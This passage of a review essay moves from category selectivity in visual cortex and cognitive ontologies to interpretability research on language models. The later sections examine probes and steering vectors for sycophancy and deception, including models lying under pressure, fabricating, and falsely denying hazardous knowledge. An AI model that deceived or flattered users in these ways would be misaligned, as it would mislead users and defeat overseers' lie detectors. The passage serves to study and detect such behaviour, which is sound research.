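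The method found the component, but researchers chose the label "food", which may be wrong. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) tested the component in six new people in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*. It again responded more to food in photographs of scenes, even in grayscale, and somewhat more to food on tabletops and similar surfaces. The preference disappeared when they cut out the food and other objects and placed them on a white background. They suggest that the selectivity may depend on the surrounding context.

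*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* offers another explanation. It reports that foods people can pick up produce responses similar to those for tools, which fits a region that processes objects people handle. It also notes that the three food studies report no selectivity for tools, although the photographs include scissors and various utensils. Only one of those studies discusses the omission, and it suggests that its authors may have looked in the wrong part of the visual cortex for tool selectivity.

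### Selective sampling

Ritchie and colleagues argue that most evidence for category selectivity comes from too few kinds of picture. They demonstrate this with scans from three people who viewed images of 720 object concepts. In a region that neuroscientists classify as face-selective, the average response was much stronger for nine face concepts than for nine object concepts, which is the standard result. When the team ranked all 720 concepts by response, the distribution had a single peak and a long tail, with no visible boundary between faces and everything else. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included some faces, animals and body parts.

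The missing boundary is weak evidence because only nine of the 720 concepts (1.25%) were faces, so even a region that sharply distinguished faces from everything else would produce a distribution with one visible peak. The top ten concepts are more informative, because a strict specialist for faces should not respond more to body parts than to some faces. Animals are a less convincing exception, since pictures of animals usually show their faces.

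Ritchie and colleagues also dispute that data-driven studies confirm the usual categories. The components these studies identify respond in a graded way, with no clear boundary between the category and everything else, and researchers interpret them with the familiar categories in mind. Ritchie and colleagues propose that these regions represent whatever is relevant to a type of behavior, such as social interaction or handling objects. On this account, food and tools activate similar areas because people grasp both. The proposal explains that overlap well, but it also depends on a list of behaviors, and researchers have to decide whether eating and hammering belong in the same category.

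Distinct patterns of activity for beaches and kitchens in the brain area known for responding to places are not enough to establish that the area represents those categories. In *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*, Watson, Andrews and Hartley (2017) used a clustering algorithm to group more than 100,000 pictures of scenes by simple visual properties, such as the orientation of edges and the level of detail in different parts of the image. The clusters did not correspond to ordinary types of scene, yet they also produced distinct patterns of activity in that area.

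A region can also look specialized while being part of a distributed code. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* describes a model with 66 dimensions derived from people's judgments of object similarity. These dimensions are spread widely over the visual cortex, but individual regions are tuned to different combinations of them, and these combinations reproduce the regions' known selectivities. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* considers a similar possibility, in which face and scene areas are different parts of one feature space for telling all kinds of objects apart. Ritchie and colleagues likewise think a code can be widely distributed even if a particular spot represents only a few dimensions.

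### The best case for specialization

Defenders of specialization have better evidence than selective responses. Researchers have used magnetic stimulation to interfere with regions of people's brains, and this can impair performance on one category while sparing others. Ritchie and colleagues object that these experiments use the same few categories as the scans. They add that people with face blindness usually have trouble with other kinds of objects too, when researchers test them systematically.

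Artificial networks allow more precise interventions. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model that processes text, images and sound. They assigned its units positions on a flat sheet, as a simplified version of the cortex, and continued training with the objective

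total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

The task loss kept the model's outputs close to those of the original. The spatial loss encouraged neighboring units to respond similarly. This training used about 4,500 videos but no category labels or brain data.

The researchers then searched the sheet using the comparisons neuroscientists use on people. Comparing faces with objects revealed a cluster of 339 units that responded more strongly to faces than to any other type of stimulus they tested. The cluster's average responses to ten types of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area. When the researchers suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part of the model, the model lost almost all its ability to identify faces but largely kept its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for any of those three categories had little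 effect on face identification.

This is strong evidence that the model handles faces partly with separate units. If the units' selective response were only a side effect of processing elsewhere, that would not explain why the model loses one ability and keeps the others. Still, the units are not strict specialists. Their preference for faces had a *d*′ of 0.36, meaning their average responses differed by about a third of a standard deviation. For normally distributed responses, this corresponds to an AUC of only 0.60. The intervention also covered just four categories, and a longer list might include other categories that depend on the same units.

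Only the additional training lacked labels, so their absence is less important than it seems. The original model had already learned from large amounts of data, which very likely included text about faces. AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained a version without the spatial loss, and its responses matched those of human brain regions about as well. The selectivity therefore didn't depend on the spatial loss, which mainly moved similar units next to one another. The researchers also introduced human categories at the testing stage by choosing which comparisons to run.

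AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched for new clusters without choosing categories in advance. They grouped video clips with a clustering algorithm, looked for groups that activated a compact part of the sheet, and checked whether the same clips activated specific areas in human brain scans. They found three reliable networks, for faces, animals and natural landscapes. Finding a face network this way is hard to explain if the category exists only in the minds of researchers. The animal and landscape networks are apparently new to neuroscience, and in people they appeared mainly in the prefrontal cortex, far from the known visual areas. The researchers caution that these two findings rest on one dataset and that no one has tested whether the human areas play a causal role.

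### Revising the list of mental functions

Some neuroscientists conclude from such disputes that the list of mental functions itself needs work. In *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* (2010), Russell Poldrack argued that the field's usual strategies may be fundamentally unable to show that a brain region serves one function selectively. He called for formal ontologies, which explicitly list mental processes and their relationships, and described the Cognitive Atlas, a project to build one.

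Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, explain the problem with an example. Suppose a perfectly pure test of working memory always activates a certain part of the frontal lobe. This shows that working memory is enough to activate the region, but not that activity in the region means that someone is using working memory, since many other processes might activate it too. By Bayes' rule,

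P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a list contains equally common processes, and a brain region always responds to one of them and has a 20% chance of responding to each of the others. When the region is active, the probability that its main process is occurring is 71% if the list has three processes, 36% if it has ten and 15% if it has thirty. Even for Broca's area, which neuroscientists have long associated with language, Pessoa cites Poldrack's estimate of only 69%.

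Poldrack and Yarkoni argue that although a single experiment cannot include enough conditions to establish that a region is selective, researchers can address this problem by combining hundreds or thousands of experiments. Schwartz, Thirion and Varoquaux (2013), in *Mapping cognitive ontologies to and from the brain*, tried this with 19 studies and 131 experimental conditions, which they labeled with 19 terms such as "face", "auditory" and "count". They found that two brain maps from the same study were typically more alike than two maps with the same label. The source dataset also sometimes mattered more than the category for Joad and colleagues' refusal directions. To avoid building what they call a study detector, Schwartz and colleagues tested their classifiers only on studies left out of the training data.

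In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Burnston (2022) gives a philosophical defense of lists whose terms describe what participants saw and did, not the mental processes involved. He argues that the brain's processing depends heavily on the task, so neuroscientists need a better taxonomy of tasks more than a better taxonomy of mental functions.

Deriving the list from data may not solve the problem either, because a taxonomy can summarize behavior well and still be a poor guide to the parts that produce it. The Big Five personality traits came from statistical analysis of data from thousands of people, but *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* notes that they do not map robustly onto standard measures of brain structure.

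Pessoa doubts that any single list will be enough. He and his colleagues described each brain region by a fingerprint, the proportions *p*ᵢ in which 20 task domains activate it, and summarized its diversity as

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

A strict specialist has a diversity of 0, and a region that all 20 domains activate equally has the maximum, ln 20, or about 3.0. Most regions fall in between, and the measure lets researchers describe them without classifying each one as a specialist or not. Diversity still depends on the list of domains. If two domains activate a region equally, its diversity is about 0.7, but merging the two domains reduces it to 0. Pessoa therefore recommends describing each region with several complementary lists of tasks.

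## Sycophancy and deception: dividing one behavior in different ways

Researchers have already used several lists to divide sycophancy, much as Pessoa recommends for brain regions. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes three main approaches, which sort cases by type of prompt, by subject, or by whether the model's answer is correct after the user objects. Other researchers separate opinions from facts. These divisions lead to different accounts of how many directions sycophancy has, but the accounts conflict less than they seem to.

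### True agreement, false agreement and praise

The distinction that Vennemeyer and colleagues draw between genuine and sycophantic agreement covers two of four possible cases:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | genuine agreement | sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | incorrect disagreement | correct disagreement |

A third behavior, sycophantic praise, is exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the claim is true. The researchers computed difference-in-means directions for all three behaviors on nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, then compared the component of each that was most consistent across datasets. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and became moderate again from layer 30 onward. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below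 0.2 throughout. The pattern was much the same in models from three developers.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement separately, even though both can produce the same words. Two ordinary properties would be enough to explain this. Suppose agreeing adds a vector *a* to the activation and disagreeing subtracts it, while a true claim adds a perpendicular vector *t* and a false one subtracts it. If the four cells of the table are equally full, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to *a* + *t* and the one for sycophantic agreement to *a* − *t*, so

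cos = (|*a*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*t*|²)

This is 0.99 when *t* is 7% as long as *a*, and 0.07 when *t* is 93% as long. The two directions would therefore separate if later layers represented the truth of the claim about as strongly as the model's agreement with it. The difference inside the model would be real, but it would not require a mechanism specifically for sycophancy.

### Double dissociation

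Steering could provide better evidence of separate mechanisms. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement raised its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected other behavior changed by only 1.0 point. Steering against genuine agreement lowered its rate by 8.7 points, with a side effect of 0.4 points.

These results resemble what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can fail while the other remains intact. For example, one patient may be unable to read but still recognize faces, while another can read but not recognize faces. Either patient alone would be weaker evidence, because the lost ability might just be the more demanding one. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, call double dissociation the gold standard for showing that two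 cognitive processes are distinct. For language models, they require that intervening on either behavior leave the other intact.

The two steering results do not meet that standard, because a single agreement dial could produce both. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. Imagine 100 prompts, half of them with true claims, and a model with one dial for how readily it agrees:

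| Dial | True claims it agrees with | False claims it agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down | 30 | 0 |
| Unsteered | 50 | 0 |
| Turned up | 50 | 20 |

Increasing the model's overall tendency to agree raises only sycophantic agreement, since genuine agreement is already at its maximum, and decreasing it lowers only genuine agreement, since sycophantic agreement is already at zero. For this reason, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down.

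The test on harder questions, from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, is more informative. The unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering along the genuine-agreement direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as the other behaviors. If one mechanism controlled both kinds of agreement, steering would probably have changed the sycophantic replies more, because there were many more of them. Results from a multi-turn test were mixed. The sycophancy vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector, but both vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

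The case for separating praise from sycophantic agreement is stronger. Both behaviors had room to increase in the main experiment, but steering toward either one increased that behavior much more than it increased the other.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, avoided unequal starting rates by comparing two kinds of agreement that both started above 90%. He presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of each topic and called a topic sycophantic if the model usually agreed with both, for instance that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. He then steered against agreement using one direction computed from all agreement and disagreement. Agreement on sycophantic topics fell by 89%, while agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%.

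This rules out a direction that affects only sycophancy, since the model also became less willing to affirm facts. The difference in size doesn't require two mechanisms. Suppose a model agrees with a claim whenever the claim's score is above zero. If a claim about cats scores 1 and one about the shape of the Earth scores 3, subtracting 2 from both reverses only the answer about cats. Buchan raises a similar possibility, that his measure captures how shallow the agreement is.

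He also found that activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along different directions. Their similarity was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when he divided the same activations at random. But the two kinds also differed in topic, with subjects such as tea and coffee in one group and subjects such as vaccines in the other, whereas the random groups had the same mix of topics. Topic may therefore explain at least some of the separation.

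### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues divide sycophancy by whether the user's statement has a correct answer. In their factual category, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts it after the user objects. In their opinion category, the model takes a neutral position, then endorses the user's view. For each category, they trained probes and computed steering vectors from 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations.

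| | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUC, trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUC, trained on facts and tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUC, trained on opinions and tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |

Opinion and factual sycophancy appear to share a representation in Gemma but not in Llama. Steering gave a similar result, though the two were only partly separable in Llama. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual vector changed it by 19. The opinion vector also changed the rate of factual sycophancy more, by 22 points compared with 11 for the factual vector.

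These findings are compatible with those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who divided agreement by whether the claim was true and did not compare facts with opinions. A model can separate sycophantic from genuine agreement and still use one direction for sycophancy about both facts and opinions, as Gemma may do. Unlike Vennemeyer and colleagues, Baez and colleagues compared giving in with holding firm and included no cases where the model should agree. Gemma's similarity of 0.84 could therefore reflect a general tendency to agree instead of something specific to sycophancy.

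Even in Llama, a single probe trained on a mixture of both categories had an AUC of 0.92 on each. If factual and opinion sycophancy had no shared mechanism and moved activations along perpendicular directions *d*₁ and *d*₂, a probe along *d*₁ + *d*₂ would still detect both, but less well than specialized probes would. With normally distributed noise of equal size in all directions, its AUC would be about 0.84 when the specialized probes reach 0.92. The mixed probe did better than that, which suggests that Llama may have a shared component that neither specialized probe found.

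This study and the one by Vennemeyer and colleagues both used activations from after the model had at least begun to answer, so the directions may partly reflect words such as "you're right". In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in activations from just before the reply, when the direction could still predict what the model would do. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, objected to the answers, and compared cases where the model switched to a wrong answer with cases where it kept the right one.

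In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, a difference-in-means direction had an AUC of 0.81 on the replies used to compute it, but only 0.53 when the researchers held out whole questions. With 1,536 dimensions and so few examples, almost any labeling will look separable on the data used to compute the direction, so studies with few examples per subtype need to test on held-out questions. With more data, the best held-out AUCs were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, while a control direction for whether the user had objected reached 1.00. These are very small models, so larger ones may still have a usable direction.

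Their output categories also changed the behavioral comparison. Qwen and Llama switched to a wrong answer at almost the same rate (41.8% and 43.1% of cases), but Llama more often withdrew its answer without giving another (8.2% against 1.4%). If both outcomes were counted together, Llama would seem clearly less stable, at 51.4% against 43.2%. Dividing the objections by style revealed another difference. "Are you sure?" worked better than an emotional appeal on Qwen, and the reverse was true for Llama.

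### Motives and impressions

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by presumed motive. They propose three modes, based on traits from HEXACO, a six-factor model of human personality:

- passive affiliative, or agreeing to preserve warmth and harmony
- strategic ingratiation, or agreeing and flattering to win approval
- defensive conflict-avoidant, or agreeing to avoid the risks of disagreement

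They wrote a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for each mode and ran Gemma-2-9B-IT on 948 situations. Linear probes identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onward. A language model that saw only the replies chose the correct condition out of five 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The perfect score is weak evidence for three motives, because the probes could have detected traces of the system prompts. Jain and colleagues therefore tried to induce the modes through the situation alone, and probes still reached 96.7% accuracy. But the text of the situations also differs between modes, which they acknowledge may explain the separation. After the researchers removed a constant difference in activations between the two setups, probes trained on one setup reached up to 81.7% accuracy on the other. This is better evidence for the modes, since a probe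 that only recognized particular system prompts should not transfer. All three modes also shared a dominant direction, which may partly reflect the taxonomy, because the researchers included the trait of flexibility in every mode.

Sycophancy can also be divided by how people perceive it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read conversations and rate the chatbot. Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers vary together, gave three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The researchers started with nine proposed dimensions and 30 questions, and kept eight questions. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, which is consistent with an overall sycophancy trait.

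That is compatible with the nearly perpendicular directions for praise and agreement. The factors describe which impressions occur together across conversations, and behaviors with separate mechanisms can still occur together. In the conversations used for the final scale, the sycophantic chatbots were told to be both agreeable and flattering, so some correlation was inevitable.

### Sycophancy as a kind of lie

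A model that knows the correct answer but repeats a user's mistake is arguably lying, so sycophancy may be a kind of deception. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) treat it this way in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's sycophantic answers, among other things. The probes transferred well among the five kinds but were barely better than chance on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them.

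Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general one. The conclusion is reasonable, though a direction that works everywhere may still be a sum of specific ones. Their steering results make the latter possibility more plausible, because specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers while the general direction slightly lowered it.

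They also propose a better way to compare probes than ordinary cosine similarity. For probe directions *a* and *b*, and a matrix Σ that describes how the test activations vary, it is

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* · *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

Weighted similarity gives little weight to dimensions in which activations barely change. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the activations' variance is 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, the directions' weighted similarity is 0.83, and they will rank real examples in a similar order. The low cosine between Llama's factual and opinion vectors therefore doesn't by itself show that they would score conversations differently, although the poor transfer suggests that they would.

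The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe that agrees with an accurate probe about the test examples will itself be accurate. The measure is useful for comparing directions, but it doesn't explain why some probes transfer.

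Training also affects how sycophancy relates to other lies. Probes for factual and other truths had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model, which had no chat training, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The same taxonomy can therefore fit one version of a model better than another.

### Sixteen types of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a much finer list. They took 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery. They used a language model to write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each type. For evasion, the honest instruction is to answer directly, and the dishonest one is to deflect or change the subject. They also made seven control pairs for non-deceptive behavior such as joking and role-play.

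They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT one of the two instructions, followed by the beginning of a factual statement, and trained a probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not work just by detecting whether the finished statement was true.

The team trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and token choices. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance (71.0% in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct), while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. The team interprets this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not particular content. But a factor explains more variance when its options differ more, and the instruction pairs probably differed much more than the three layers or the lists of short facts did. The choice of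 instructions mattered a great deal in this experiment, but the probes could be responding to traces of the instructions' wording instead of intent.

The researchers then tested the probes on ten datasets of more realistic lies:

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-based probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

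They conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that developers should match probes to the kind of deception they are worried about.

### Choosing the best of many probes

The last row of that table overstates the benefit of matching, because the researchers chose each probe on the results they then reported. Even if all the probes were equally good, the highest score would be above average by luck. If their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected highest score for probes with a true AUC of 0.70 is:

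| Number of probes | Error of 0.03 | Error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 23 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

If the typical error were only 0.03, choosing the best of 23 would thus raise an AUC of 0.70 to about 0.76. Errors of this size are realistic, since the standard error at an AUC of 0.70 is about 0.04 for a dataset with 100 honest and 100 deceptive replies, and about 0.07 for the smallest dataset, which has 27 of each. But all the probes scored the same replies, so their errors are probably correlated, which reduces the effect of selection.

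Three of the ten datasets account for more than half of the total gain over the baseline. On the other seven, the average gain was about 0.065, only slightly more than selection alone could produce. The largest gain, from an AUC of 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset in which models lie about known facts under pressure. That gain is far too large to be luck, but the baseline probe was worse than chance on this dataset, and reversing its scores would have given 0.626.

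In one of two checks that support their conclusion, Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked it on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with the 6.25% expected from picking one of the 16 probes at random, so some probes really are better than others on particular datasets. The evidence was much weaker for one of the three datasets with the largest gains, where the rankings on the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20. They report only the chosen probe's rank on the other half, not its AUC, which would have been an estimate free of selection bias.

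The other check tested whether the type labels predict which probe will work. The researchers generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types and tested all the probes on it. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the baseline for 12. This is good evidence that the labels carry some information, but for half of the types the matching probe was not in the top three. The researchers also made the new datasets by prompting a model to show the behavior, so the data are closer to the probes' training data than spontaneous lies would be.

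The list may separate types that the probes do not distinguish. When the researchers grouped probes by how similarly they scored replies, the 16 types fell into four clusters. White lies, exaggeration, evasion, false alarms, forgery and tricks formed one cluster, with an average correlation of 0.85. A probe for white lies that ranks below the other five in its cluster may therefore still be detecting what it was meant to detect.

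Selection also favors finer categories in steering experiments, because they give researchers more settings to choose from. Baez and colleagues reduced Llama's factual sycophancy to 11% and its opinion sycophancy to 14% with one combined vector. With separate factual and opinion vectors, each with its own strength, they reduced the rates to 9% and 7%. The combined vector probably lies close to the plane spanned by the two separate ones, so searching that whole plane should do at least about as well, even if the distinction between the subtypes is meaningless. Two arbitrary vectors with separately adjustable strengths would have been a useful comparison.

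### Lie types on new data

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a shorter list: fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They added examples of these lies to a probe's training data and tested the probe on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models told themselves. The best addition at each of two depths was:

| What the model lies about | 20% of the way through the model | 66% of the way through |
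|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, such as whether it is an AI | exaggeration | fabrication |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | no addition | no addition |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | fabrication | omission |
| Whether it knows hazardous information | omission | omission |

No type of lie was best throughout, and a mixture of all three was never best. Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so some of these differences may be noise. The lack of a stable order is a reason not to call one type of lie easier to detect than another.

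Dividing lies by subject can give the opposite impression. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history perfectly. But every lie came from the same role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

A division by what prompts the lie leads to another result. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told on instruction with lies it told because the scenario gave it a reason to. The corresponding directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Luikham then trained probes to label replies as fabrication, omission or honest:

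| Correctly labeled | Fabrications | Omissions | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on spontaneous lies, tested on instructed lies | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Trained on instructed lies, tested on spontaneous lies | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

A study of only instructed lies could find a perfect separation between fabrication and omission that mostly disappears when the model lies spontaneously. The advantage was reversed for steering, where directions from instructed lies generally had larger effects. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe trained on them has to learn something more general. These results come from one model and mostly from scenarios that another language model wrote.

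### Directions meant to transfer

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid training on any particular type of lie. They had models play honest and deceptive characters and used the difference in average activations as a persona direction. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this direction had an average AUC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also did better than such probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but worse on Qwen (0.453 against 0.559).

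The researchers added ten roles about knowing and not knowing things to an existing set of characters. This raised the average AUC on Llama by 0.101 when they used the direction without training on the benchmark. To check whether the gain depended on those particular roles, they added randomly chosen roles to other random sets of characters. About one in six of these additions helped as much, so the gain may have had little to do with the new categories.

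They also found that their persona directions mostly followed wording on false denials of knowledge, an important type of lie. In the Liars' Bench dataset on hazardous information, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, while most honest replies claimed knowledge. A rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUC of 0.916. This difference in wording may also explain why most probes in the study by Moustafa and colleagues scored far below 0.5 on this dataset. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that models represent such denials in the opposite way to fabrications, but a probe that associates claims of knowledge with lying would produce the same result.

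Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest replies that used the same words, such as "I do not know the answer." They also built a knowledge direction by contrasting questions that a model could answer with questions that nobody could, and writing the same denial after both. As a control, they scored 1,000 random directions:

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit of the central 95% of random directions |
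|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

With the wording fixed, the persona directions clearly beat the random ones only on Mistral. The knowledge direction beat them clearly on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. The Gemma comparison is inconclusive because it included only 34 lies and the responses shared only an opening sentence. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so the knowledge direction could have detected a difference in the questions.

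When Al Zami and colleagues left out the dataset on hazardous information, their best direction for detecting Llama's lies was one that contrasted sycophantic characters with anti-sycophantic ones. Its average AUC was 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the direction that contrasted deceptive characters with honest ones. Yet Ying and colleagues' probes for true and false statements mostly failed to detect sycophantic lies in the same model. Whether sycophancy and deception appear to share a representation therefore depends partly on which category the training examples come from.

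## Personality traits and roles: which axes survive a change of list

Some researchers who study personality in language models use a top-down taxonomy, choosing a few traits and computing a direction for each. Others use a bottom-up taxonomy, collecting hundreds of roles or traits and looking for the main axes along which the model's activations for them vary. In both cases, an axis is more likely to belong to the model itself if it reappears with a different list.

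### One direction for each chosen trait

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model uses this description to write pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The researchers run the model under study with both prompts, and another model judges how strongly each reply shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't. Steering with this vector strengthens or weakens the trait.

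Each trait has its own comparison set, which avoids some of the problems of a shared one. But Chen and colleagues' traits included evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and the opposite of each is something like good assistant behavior. The vectors may share a component for that reason alone.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, applied the same subtraction to the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To score a model's default personality, they measure how far a neutral prompt lies along each vector. Let *h*₊, *h*₋ and *h*₀ be the average activations for the encouraging, discouraging and neutral prompts, and *v* = *h*₊ − *h*₋. If a judge gives the encouraged and discouraged replies average scores of *s*₊ and *s*₋, then

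score = *s*₋ + *c*(*s*₊ − *s*₋), where *c* = (*h*₀ − *h*₋)·*v* / (*v*·*v*)

For example, if *s*₋ is 10, *s*₊ is 90 and the neutral prompt lies 40% of the way along the vector, the score is 42. Ma and colleagues report that these scores are more stable than questionnaire results when the wording changes. However, the formula returns a score for any trait someone can write prompts for, whether or not the model has an axis for it. Five traits give five vectors, or ten if each end of a trait has its own vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such a version for the Big Five.

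In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) compared chosen traits with directions that need no trait labels. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, which gave each character five trait scores and a written self-description. They then gave the model these descriptions along with unrelated questions, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait score.

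The five directions were nearly perpendicular, but this does not establish that the traits are independent. Ten questionnaire items scored from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals for a trait, and the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same total, so each regression had at most 41 data points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Directions fitted to so few points can be nearly perpendicular even when the traits overlap, because each also fits chance features of its own averages. The directions did contain information about the traits, since they cleanly separated adjectives associated with opposite ends of each trait.

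The directions of highest variance were almost perpendicular to the trait directions. Frising and Balcells suggest that these high-variance directions contain no information about the traits. That is too strong, because regression gives less weight to dimensions along which the activations vary more, all else being equal. Still, the result does not support the idea that the Big Five are the model's main personality axes.

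Steering results were also mixed. When the model chose the five of ten statements that best described it, some extraversion vectors shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted ones. The effect disappeared when the prompt also described a character, and the vectors hardly changed the model's answers to open-ended questions. A direction that normally controls the model's personality would probably have had a broader effect.

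### The main axes of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) started from a list of 275 roles instead of a theory of personality. They wrote the list with Claude Sonnet 4, and it includes *gamer*, *consultant*, *oracle* and *hive*. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, which the researchers combined with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies per role. They ran the experiment on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

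A judge model sorted the replies by whether the tested model fully played the role, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-playing, so one role could produce two vectors. After removing groups with fewer than ten replies, they had 377 to 463 vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis. The first step is to subtract the average vector *r̄* from each role vector *r*ᵢ. For any direction *u* of length 1, the variance of the *n* vectors along it is

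*V*(*u*) = (1/*n*) Σ ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)·*u*)²

The first component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier ones. The components have no names, so a researcher has to look at the roles at each end and decide what they have in common.

Fantastical or theatrical roles such as *bard*, *ghost* and *trickster* were at one end of the first component, and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* were at the other. The models' default activations, recorded without a role prompt or with instructions to respond normally, lay close to the evaluator end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, they were 0.03 from the nearer end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as closeness to the default assistant.

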